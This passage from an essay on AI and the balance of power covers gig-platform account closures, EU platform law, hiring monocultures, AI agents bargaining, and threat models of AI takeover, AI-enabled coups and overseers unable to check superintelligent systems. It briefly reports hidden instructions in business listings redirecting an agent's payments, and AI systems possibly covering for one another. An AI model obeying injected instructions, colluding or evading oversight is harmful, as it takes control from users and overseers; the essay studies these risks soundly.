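The AI system can single out one person, as the office can, but it acts for a private company that may not owe the courier a hearing. A human dispatcher could also drop a courier without a hearing, so this problem is older than AI, but software makes it easy to do this to thousands of people. It matters little to the courier whether the system has its own aims or only carries out the company's.

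A single courier has little leverage over a platform with 5,000 couriers, because the platform loses almost nothing if one stays at home. It would lose a lot if they all logged off on a Friday evening, but its software could raise the pay for each delivery until enough of them logged back in.

### Account closures on work platforms

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo already use software to assign work, set pay and close accounts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union work through platforms like these. It also cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had closed or suspended their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

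If those answers are accurate, roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed had lost access to their work over something they hadn't done. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and workers can't always tell whether software or a person closed their account. Some appeals succeed, according to the survey. But a courier who wins after three months has still lost three months' income, and many can't afford to. Simet and Bacciarelli report that about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Over half said that, at least once in the past year, they had gone a whole day without eating properly because they lacked money.

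Drivers have had some success in court. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions, although the company argued that this would reveal trade secrets. The ruling came more than two years after the drivers sued.

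In August 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over similar practices. Uber's software could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent closure of their accounts. The regulator examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case concerned the rules on automated decisions and on telling people how a company uses their data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo (2026),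 in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

So a state can have strong leverage over a company that uses AI, even when the company's workers have very little. But this leverage works slowly. The fine came four years after the period the regulator examined, and such fines go to the government, not the drivers.

### What the European Union now requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is a newer law that gives workers some of the protections people have against a government office. It deals with most of the questions in the table.

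Platforms must tell workers the main factors their systems consider, how much each one counts, and the grounds for closing accounts. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and name someone the worker can discuss it with. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

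The directive also makes it easier to leave a platform. Workers can have their ratings and reviews sent to another one, so a courier with 4,000 good deliveries doesn't have to start again from nothing. To protect workers who organise, the European Union bars platforms from processing their private conversations or using personal data to predict whether they will take collective action. These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees. A separate rule treats people as employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

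Workers still can't replace the software, but at least every two years, platforms must evaluate how its decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds that decisions have violated someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent further violations, which can include changing the system or abandoning it. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no similar process for using individual errors to correct the rule that caused them.

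Requiring a human decision may achieve less than it seems to, since people who check a machine's decisions often approve them by reflex. Most workers also don't have these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some countries will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

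### Close dealings and speed

A licensing office may look at a courier's file once a year, and a market reflects only what the courier sells and at what price. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe markets and bureaucracies as regularly indifferent to individuals. That indifference can be cruel, but it also leaves people alone. A platform's software, by contrast, can track a courier's location, speed and refused jobs all day.

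An AI system that deals with someone continuously can apply pressure in small amounts. For example, it can offer a courier slightly worse deliveries for a week instead of closing their account. The courier may never notice, and there is no single decision to appeal. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The riders could prove this partly because the penalty followed a rule they could describe to a judge. A system that adjusted each rider's offers separately would be harder to challenge.

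People may also comply before the system does anything. In Human Rights Watch's research in a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted rides they thought were unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. This is close to what Pettit calls domination.

Dealing closely with the system can also help the courier. A system that knows the courier's usual routes could recognise that a missed delivery was caused by a flooded road, which an annual licence review would probably overlook. It could also answer questions at any hour and in any language.

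Speed can likewise make a mistake both more widespread and easier to reverse. If 20 officials each decide ten cases a day, and someone notices after five days that they are applying a faulty rule, they will have decided 1,000 cases. Software that checks 50,000 accounts overnight could apply the same rule to all of them before anyone comes to work. But the company could also reverse the resulting account closures all at once, whereas the officials might have to reopen 1,000 files by hand. Speed does most damage when people can't undo the harm, for example when couriers miss their rent while waiting for their accounts to be restored.

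### When everyone uses the same model

Leaving one employer for another only helps if the other might decide differently. Suppose five employers each reject 30% of applicants, and their decisions are independent. The share of applicants that all five reject is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243,

or about 0.24%. If all five use the same model on the same information, the share is 30%. Out of 10,000 applicants, that is 3,000 people with no offer instead of 24.

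The average applicant gets 3.5 acceptances from five applications either way. With independent decisions, nearly everyone gets some of them. With a shared model, 70% of people get all five and the rest get none. Even a small overlap makes a big difference. If the five employers reach the same verdict on one applicant in ten, and decide independently about the others, the share that all of them reject is

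0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.00243,

which is about 3.2%, or 13 times the share under full independence.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and compares their results with those of people already in the job. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions. Only 42 of the models are known to have served more than one employer, but they all drew on largely the same games. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, and human recruiters usually did not consider those applications as a result.

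Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%, by a rough calculation from the average rejection rate. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, again more than independent decisions would have produced.

Part of this pattern may have nothing to do with AI. Five human recruiters who all wanted the same skills would often reject the same people, because some applicants are weaker than others. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave employers less reason to agree about them. The pymetrics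 data show that rejections cluster, but not how much they would have clustered with human recruiters.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without one, however many models the employers use. When one employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the best of those who remain, even if both use the same ranking. On this view, the 30% in the calculation above is misleading, because employers who turned away so many people would still have jobs to fill. Employers might also avoid interviewing the same people as each other, a possibility that *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines.

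This reply works well for jobs but less well for the courier. A platform that checks accounts for fraud closes every account above some level of suspicion. It has no fixed number of places to fill, and it doesn't reinstate the least suspicious person it rejected. If five platforms use the same fraud model, one mistake can exclude a courier from all five without anyone else benefiting.

A shared model could also exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that any decent model will change its assessment of people who gain experience or qualifications, but that depends on how companies use it. Pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once could be judged on that result in applications for almost a year.

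Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of different language models are strongly correlated. Farrell and Shalizi point out that statistical models gain accuracy in common situations by losing some in rare ones. Several systems could therefore all misjudge a courier with an unusual work history.

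When competing companies use identical models, a market can become more like a single government office. A courier may have five platforms to choose from, but if all five use the same model, the courier in practice faces one decision-maker. Unlike the government office, the platforms have no duty to hear appeals.

### What makes AI easier to control

An AI system is in several ways easier to control than an office or a market. A company can test it before using it. A researcher who wants to find out whether an official treats foreign names unfairly might send in matched applications and hope the official doesn't notice. With an AI system, the researcher can run the same application a thousand times, changing only the name.

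Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics calculate how 939 real applicants would have done with each of 495 models, a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. Every applicant would have got at least 52 recommendations, including some who had got none for the jobs they actually applied for. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar people had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

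Tests can still miss a problem if they measure the wrong thing. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally become concerned when the ratio is below 0.8. But for about 11% of the positions with enough data, the models recommended Black applicants significantly less often than the most successful group, at a ratio below 0.8. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each of its models, and had found no problem in its own published analysis, which pooled the positions.

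Software can keep a complete record of the information it had and what it did with it. An official may not remember why they refused a licence, or may invent a respectable reason afterwards. People can ask an AI system whether it would have closed a courier's account if the courier had missed one fewer delivery. The system's explanation may be no more reliable than the official's, but someone with access to the system can check it by changing the number of missed deliveries and running the decision again.

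When a test reveals a fault, retraining one model can correct every copy. A government that wants 10,000 officials to change their habits has to train all of them, and some will carry on as before. Although a single model shared by employers spreads its mistakes to all of them, Hedden and Raghavan think it could also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because one repair can reach every employer.

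People can also switch off an AI system, whereas nobody can switch off a market, and closing a government department may take years. But switching off the system is only a real option for people who can manage without it.

These advantages belong mainly to whoever runs the system. The courier can't rerun the decision, read the record or retrain the model. Bommasani and colleagues could do their research only because pymetrics agreed to share its data. An AI system can therefore be much easier for a company to control than a human workforce, yet harder for the courier to influence than a licensing office. Laws that give workers, courts and researchers access to these systems can narrow that difference in control.

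### Whether corporations are already superhuman agents

Large corporations can do things that no individual could. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses this fact to test a common argument that advanced AI would take control of the future. The argument is roughly that highly capable AI systems will probably have goals, that it is hard to give them goals people would be happy with, and that the most capable systems will end up with most of the power.

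Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument and finds that most of it still works. Corporations have goals, and nobody knows how to make those goals match exactly what is good for people. A firm that pursues only revenue can be useful for years while it gathers the influence to do harm. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people expect them to destroy humanity, so the original argument seems to prove too much.

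Grace anticipates three replies: corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent; corporations may not be smart enough to take over; and corporations may not pursue their goals consistently enough. Grace argues that anyone who gives these replies has to add them to the argument about AI and show that AI systems would be different.

The strongest reply seems to be that a corporation depends on people. A mining company that decided to poison a town's water would need engineers to do it and managers to keep quiet, and any of them could refuse or call the police. The company also needs customers, lenders and a government that recognises its contracts. An AI system that could do the engineers' work wouldn't need their agreement. It could also run thousands of copies of itself, which a corporation can't do with its best manager.

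The history of the British East India Company gives this reply some support. The Company ruled much of India for about a century. It had its own army and collected its own taxes, and the people it ruled had no vote in London. It was close to the hypothetical corporation in Grace's comparison, and millions of people lost much of their control to it. But it still depended on soldiers and on Parliament. After a large part of its army rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the Crown. Corporations are therefore not always safe, but they are fairly safe when other people and institutions have leverage over them. AI systems might be too if that leverage lasted.

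### Overseers who can't follow the reasoning

People can also oversee corporations because they can understand them. A judge can read the directors' emails and follow their reasoning, however large the company is. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that all government rests on this kind of understanding. Theories of legitimate power assume that citizens can follow officials' reasons and judge whether their decisions were good. This requires "cognitive comparability", meaning that the minds of those who govern and those they govern work in roughly the same way. The assumption went unstated because it had always been true.

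Experts already know more than the people who oversee them, which Rost calls a bounded gap. Few legislators could run a central bank, but they can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bank's governor with help from their own economists, and appoint someone else. These checks are largely independent, so if the bank is secretive about its reasoning, legislators can still replace its leaders.

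Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI system with authority over one area of policy, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. The system tries to do its job, and people have the legal right to suspend it. Rost argues that the checks would now fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's performance. People couldn't follow its reasons, so they couldn't tell whether its answers to their questions were good or when to replace it.

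The arithmetic is the same as for the five employers. If each of three checks has a 20% chance of missing a serious mistake, and they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they always fail together, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and adding a fourth check of the same kind wouldn't help.

Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility as reasons why people might not understand a system. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing offenders. The program was opaque because its developer kept its workings secret, and disclosure could have solved that. The reasoning of a superintelligent system might be incomprehensible even if people could see all of it. Better tools for examining AI systems would reduce opacity but might not make such reasoning comprehensible.

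The imagined system fails four of the six requirements that Rost applies, and would fail them however people built it. Better institutions might solve two of these problems, which are that its authority tends to spread into new areas and that relying on a single system is dangerous. Solving the other two would take new political theory to explain how such a system could justify its decisions to people and how people could avoid being dominated by it.

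One objection is that Rost measures the system against democratic ideals it was bound to fall short of. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, so the test doesn't guarantee failure. This reply is only partly convincing, because Rost defines a gap as "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. That makes it close to true by definition that the checks fail there. It is still unclear whether real AI systems will create such a gap, and in which areas.

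People can often judge results without understanding how someone reached them, as patients do with surgeons and legislators do with central banks. Rost accepts that this is the most promising basis for giving an AI system authority, but warns that a superintelligent system could influence the measures by which people judge it. It might also change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. These problems are serious for a system that manages a whole economy but matter less for the courier's account, because a person can check whether the courier was at the customer's door at 7:40, even if the model that raised the suspicion is complicated.

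Overseers could also use AI. Grace argues that people with good AI tools might not be far behind AI systems that act for themselves, at least on large, important tasks where there is time to use the tools. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different objectives could check each other. This would work only if the systems had no reason to cover for one another and made different mistakes, but the language models studied so far often make the same ones.

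## Whether AI widens or narrows the gaps in power between people

People with good AI tools may be able to keep up with AI systems that act for themselves, but some people will have far better tools than others. Control that one person loses can also pass to someone else. For example, when a platform's software takes over decisions that couriers used to make, the company gains the control the couriers lose. AI could therefore make power more unequal even if humanity as a whole lost no control.

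Suppose a tenant is fighting an eviction, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the legal work done on the case. The tenant can manage one hour and the landlord's lawyers nine, so the tenant has a 10% chance. If AI adds the equivalent of ten hours of work to each side, the tenant's chance rises to 11/30, or about 37%. If AI instead makes every hour ten times as productive, the chance stays at 10%. If the landlord can afford a better system that makes each hour twenty times as productive, while the tenant's remains at ten, the tenant's chance falls to 10/190, or about 5%.

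Real cases also depend on who is right. But the example shows that AI's effect on inequality depends on whether it gives everyone the same help or multiplies what they already have, and on who gets the best systems.

### Needing fewer people to hold power

A company that builds a leading model decides who may use it, and can use it before anyone else. Models that anyone can download reduce this advantage, but running them still takes computing power. Someone with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies, whether to find a new medicine or to lobby a government. Rich people have always had more influence, but to use it they have had to hire lawyers, managers and guards, who could refuse or resign.

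Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply this reasoning to coups. Some past coups, such as Kapp's in Berlin in 1920, failed because soldiers or officials refused to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might need only a few helpers. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to the law, hidden loyalties that a developer could train into systems that others then adopt, and a few people having sole access to the strongest systems.

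The number of people who have to know about an unlawful plan matters partly because any of them could expose it. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody exposes the plan is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 people (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and 74% with 30. AI systems could expose the plan too, but copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so a thousand copies might be little more likely to expose it than one.

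One objection is that no army or government can yet do without most of its people, and both tend to adopt new technology slowly. A group planning a coup would also need AI well ahead of everyone else's, since rivals with similar systems could detect the plan or resist it. This is a reason to give several institutions access to the strongest systems, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, but wider access also makes it easier for criminals to misuse those systems.

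According to one reply in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a coup by humans would not make a takeover by AI less likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI systems had aims of their own, the coup would give them an opportunity to take power themselves. A successful coup would be some evidence that the systems obeyed their users, but everyone else would still have lost power to the plotters.

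### When AI agents bargain for people

AI can also shift power in a much more ordinary way, through bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When weak models bought from DeepSeek-R1, then a strong model, they paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than another copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When weak models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they took in 6.9% to 14.1% less.

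These price differences can cause much larger differences in profit. A shop that buys a bicycle for $800 and normally sells it for $1,000 makes a profit of $200. If its agent gets 14% less, the profit falls by 70%, to $60. A small shop with a cheap agent may therefore have more to lose than its customers.

Weak agents were also more likely to exceed their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. This never happened when the budget covered the retail price, so it would mostly hurt people who were short of money. Having more money didn't always help, though, because agents with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price early, and some revealed their budget and ended up paying more than the retail price.

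All these models are now old, and the money was imaginary. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them again. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

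In two of the three other versions Anthropic ran for comparison, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

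Buyers with weaker agents lost much more in Anthropic's experiment than in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, perhaps because the experiment's second-hand goods had no retail price to compare against. If so, the quality of an agent may matter most for things whose value is hard to look up, such as a used car, a freelance job or an insurance settlement. The estimates are rough because agents chose which deals to make, so part of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better deals.

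People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Still, someone who loses a few dollars on every deal but thinks each one was fair has no reason to complain or look for a better agent.

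Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked for. Anthropic notes that another study found people's instructions did affect results. If that finding holds more widely, people who knew how to use a model well would still have an advantage even if everyone had the same one.

In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built, a fast response mattered more than price or quality. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, and the customers' agents took the first offer they received 10 to 30 times as often as the third. A restaurant could therefore gain more by responding faster than by improving its food, which favours businesses that can afford faster computers.

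Businesses could also easily trick some of the customers' agents by claiming false awards or hiding instructions to the agent in their descriptions. These tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but some redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. The cheapest models weren't always the worst, though. When the researchers gave agents the three best matches instead of making them search, two small models that anyone can download came close to the commercial ones. Good public search tools might therefore help people with weak agents as much as better agents would.

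A better model can't remove every disadvantage. In a standard theory of bargaining by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. If a deal keeps a fraction b of its value to the buyer each round and a fraction s of its value to the seller, a buyer who makes the first offer gets a share of the gains equal to

(1 − s) / (1 − bs).

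In Rubinstein's bargaining formula, where patience is scored from 0 to 1 and the buyer makes the first offer, a buyer at 0.9 facing a seller at 0.4 gets 94% of the gains from the trade. If the scores are swapped, the buyer gets 16%. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tried these values on AI agents bargaining in a supply chain. In one set of tests with OpenAI models, patient buyers got 75.5% of the gains and impatient ones got 37.4%. The agents also had private information, which the formula ignores, so the results needn't match it. The results still suggest that a person who has to sell a car this week to pay the rent will do badly even with an excellent agent, because the buyer can wait.

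*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents: giving everyone a basic agent and limiting agents to dealing with others of similar ability. It suggests that a solution is unlikely to come easily. It also leaves open whether unequal agents would be worse than the inequalities people already face, and argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms. An agent can compare ten shops in seconds and ignore the order in which each lists its products. But platforms may resist. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

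*Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that many of the factors that could make agents unequal, such as the design of models and markets, could also make them more equal. It warns that patterns of use will be much harder to change once people are used to them. This seems especially likely if the people who lose out don't know it.

### Help for people who had none

A tenant whose AI agent is slightly worse than the landlord's may still be far better off than a tenant with no help at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

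Some evidence suggests that AI already helps people complain effectively. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim examined more than 820,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to win some relief from the company. People who use AI may differ in other ways, but in the researchers' experiments, AI also made complaints more persuasive. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text of such complaints by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, which is encouraging because new technology usually reaches educated people first.

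The evidence from courts is more mixed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, such as judgments that don't exist. Many of these people had no lawyer. A law firm can check an AI system's work before filing it, but a tenant who uses AI because they can't afford a lawyer may not know how.

In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. Patients using AI alone may benefit less. In an experiment with about 1,300 people in Britain, Andrew Bean and colleagues found that chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given a description of an illness. People who described the same illness to the same chatbots named a relevant condition about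 a third of the time, no better than people using their usual methods. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

Studies have found that AI can either narrow or widen gaps in what people can do. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service workers by 14% on average and by 34% among the least experienced. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, those who were already doing well earned about 15% more, and those who were struggling earned about 8% less. The customer-service assistant suggested replies to specific questions, whereas the business owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. AI may therefore help weaker performers most when it does a well-defined job for them.

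A company with a stake in a local council's decisions can pay someone to attend every meeting, but most residents can't. *Building Political Superintelligence*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, proposes giving everyone AI delegates that would watch council and school board meetings, warn people about decisions that affect them, claim benefits they had never applied for, and track what their representatives do between elections. A resident who works nights could then learn that the council planned to close the hospital in time to object.

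Hall also describes what could go wrong. When Hall's team gave agents repetitive work, the agents became more likely to talk like aggrieved Marxists, so a delegate's political views might drift away from its user's. In another experiment, AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers fairly well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them. The delegate would also run on a model that a company controls, so a user who asked it to file a complaint against that company couldn't be sure it would do its best.

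Hall suggests testing delegates where mistakes do little harm, and giving them something like a lawyer's duty to put the client first. That duty would need technical checks so people could tell if the company had altered their delegate. Most of this is still a plan, and there is much less evidence about delegates than about AI-written complaints.

Even good AI delegates would help more with some of these tasks than others. A family claiming a benefit it is entitled to doesn't have to compete with anyone. People who comment on a proposed regulation compete for officials' attention, including with companies that can also use AI to write comments. In 2017, before chatbots could write such comments well, the US telecommunications regulator received about 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from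 a campaign funded by broadband companies. If writing comments with AI takes almost no effort, officials may stop reading them, and people with no other way to reach officials would lose the most.

### Leverage between governments and AI companies

A dispute in 2026 showed that even the leading AI companies can have less power than a government. Early that year, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Pentagon responded by naming Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. The dispute went to two federal courts.

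On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company shut off both models, its newest, for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were American.

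The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress other agencies hadn't reviewed it and didn't need to. Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations in late June, then lifted the controls on both models a few days later. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

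Other companies felt the same pressure. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, while saying that this shouldn't become the long-term default. In August, the government reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for new models but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework isn't really voluntary.

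The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that officials who can block a company's sales have great leverage, because they can demand concessions before letting it sell anything. Those demands might start with safety and extend to what a model may say. The danger is greater when the rules are secret, because neither voters nor courts can easily tell what the government has asked for. But if a government couldn't stop a dangerous model, the company that profits from it would decide whether to release it.

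Companies have leverage too. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had something the military wanted, though refusing had consequences for the company. Companies can also try to shape the rules, for example by lobbying for a law that would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a law would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also make models with serious but uncertain dangers harder to stop.

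Reassuringly, neither side could simply dictate to the other. But the people who relied on Fable and Mythos had no say in the order, and those outside the United States couldn't vote for the government that issued it. Their main protection was the ability to switch to another company's model.

### A map of who can check whom

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) try to describe all these relationships at once. They argue that some AI systems now count as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. Each actor can use economic, legal or physical power, control information, or shape the stories people believe. The table gives some of their examples of how each actor can check the others.

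| Who acts | On people | On the state | On companies | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | Voting, protest | Strikes, lawsuits, buying elsewhere | Refusing to use it |
| The state | Policing, surveillance | | Regulation, taxes, competition law | Bans, export controls |
| Companies | Prices, product design | Lobbying, donations | | Ownership, limits on what it can do |
| AI | Manipulating choices, polarising people | Outpacing regulation, misinformation | Replacing workers, disrupting markets | |

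The map helps identify checks that depend on each other. Strikes work only if companies need workers, so AI that replaces workers also weakens people's power over companies. The map also helps explain why a rule aimed at one relationship can change another. Export controls on AI, for example, gave the US government more leverage over the companies that make it.

The bottom row of the map is less convincing. People vote and governments regulate to restrain someone, while most of the entries for AI are side effects. For example, an AI system that replaces workers isn't holding a company to account. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count something as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass it. They exclude markets, which have no single source of decisions, but their test seems to include a simple credit-scoring formula.

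An example from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggests that the power often lies with people rather than with AI. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm marked down pupils at disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. The researchers conclude that AI has only borrowed legitimacy, because it can't explain itself, apologise or promise to do better. They are right, but the example also suggests that the algorithm had no power of its own. The government chose it and dropped it, and the pupils had leverage over the government. Calling the algorithm an actor could make it easier for ministers to blame it.

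The map also treats people as a single actor, so it can't show whether AI makes some of them more powerful at the expense of others. The tenant and the landlord both count as "people", as do the founder of an AI company and a courier whose account the company's software closes. The map would stay the same if the founder gained as much influence as a million couriers lost.

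## Whether one loss of control leads to others

A company that gains influence by replacing workers can use some of it to weaken the laws that protect workers. If that works, it can replace more of them and gain more influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of control over the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another in this way until people can no longer reverse them.

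Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between markets, governments and the public can spread harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Many people expect these connections to stop one loss of control from leading to others, because governments regulate markets, and voters and journalists restrain governments. But tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway both the law and public opinion. Solving a problem in one area can also move it to another. To protect citizens from AI-generated propaganda, a government may need more power over what people publish, which makes citizens depend more on its good intentions.

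*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because people's values shape politics, and politics shapes the rules for business. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers dispute this. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual algorithmic one, and their political attitudes barely changed. A loop that starts with work and wages is easier to test.

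### From lower wages to faster replacement

Suppose AI reduces the demand for workers in some industry. Their wages fall, and their unions lose members and money. Politicians who relied on the unions for donations and volunteers have more reason to listen to the companies, so they relax the rules on replacing workers. The companies then replace workers faster, and wages fall further.

The best evidence on the middle of this loop comes from industrial robots. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) studied regions of 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, the share of workers in unions fell by about a third of a standard deviation, mainly because jobs moved from heavily unionised industries to less unionised ones. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear evidence that union membership fell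 within the industries that installed the most robots.

In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) studied how robots affected unions and their influence in the US Congress. Between 2004 and 2014, one more robot per thousand workers in a district led to about 700 fewer union members and smaller campaign contributions from workers. It also made the district's representative less likely to vote as unions wanted, by 1.3 percentage points in one estimate and two in another. Balcázar found no effect on strikes. The effects were larger in districts with more skilled workers. Balcázar's explanation is that robots make these workers more productive, so they gain less from union activity. If that is right, unions can weaken even where many of their potential members are doing well.

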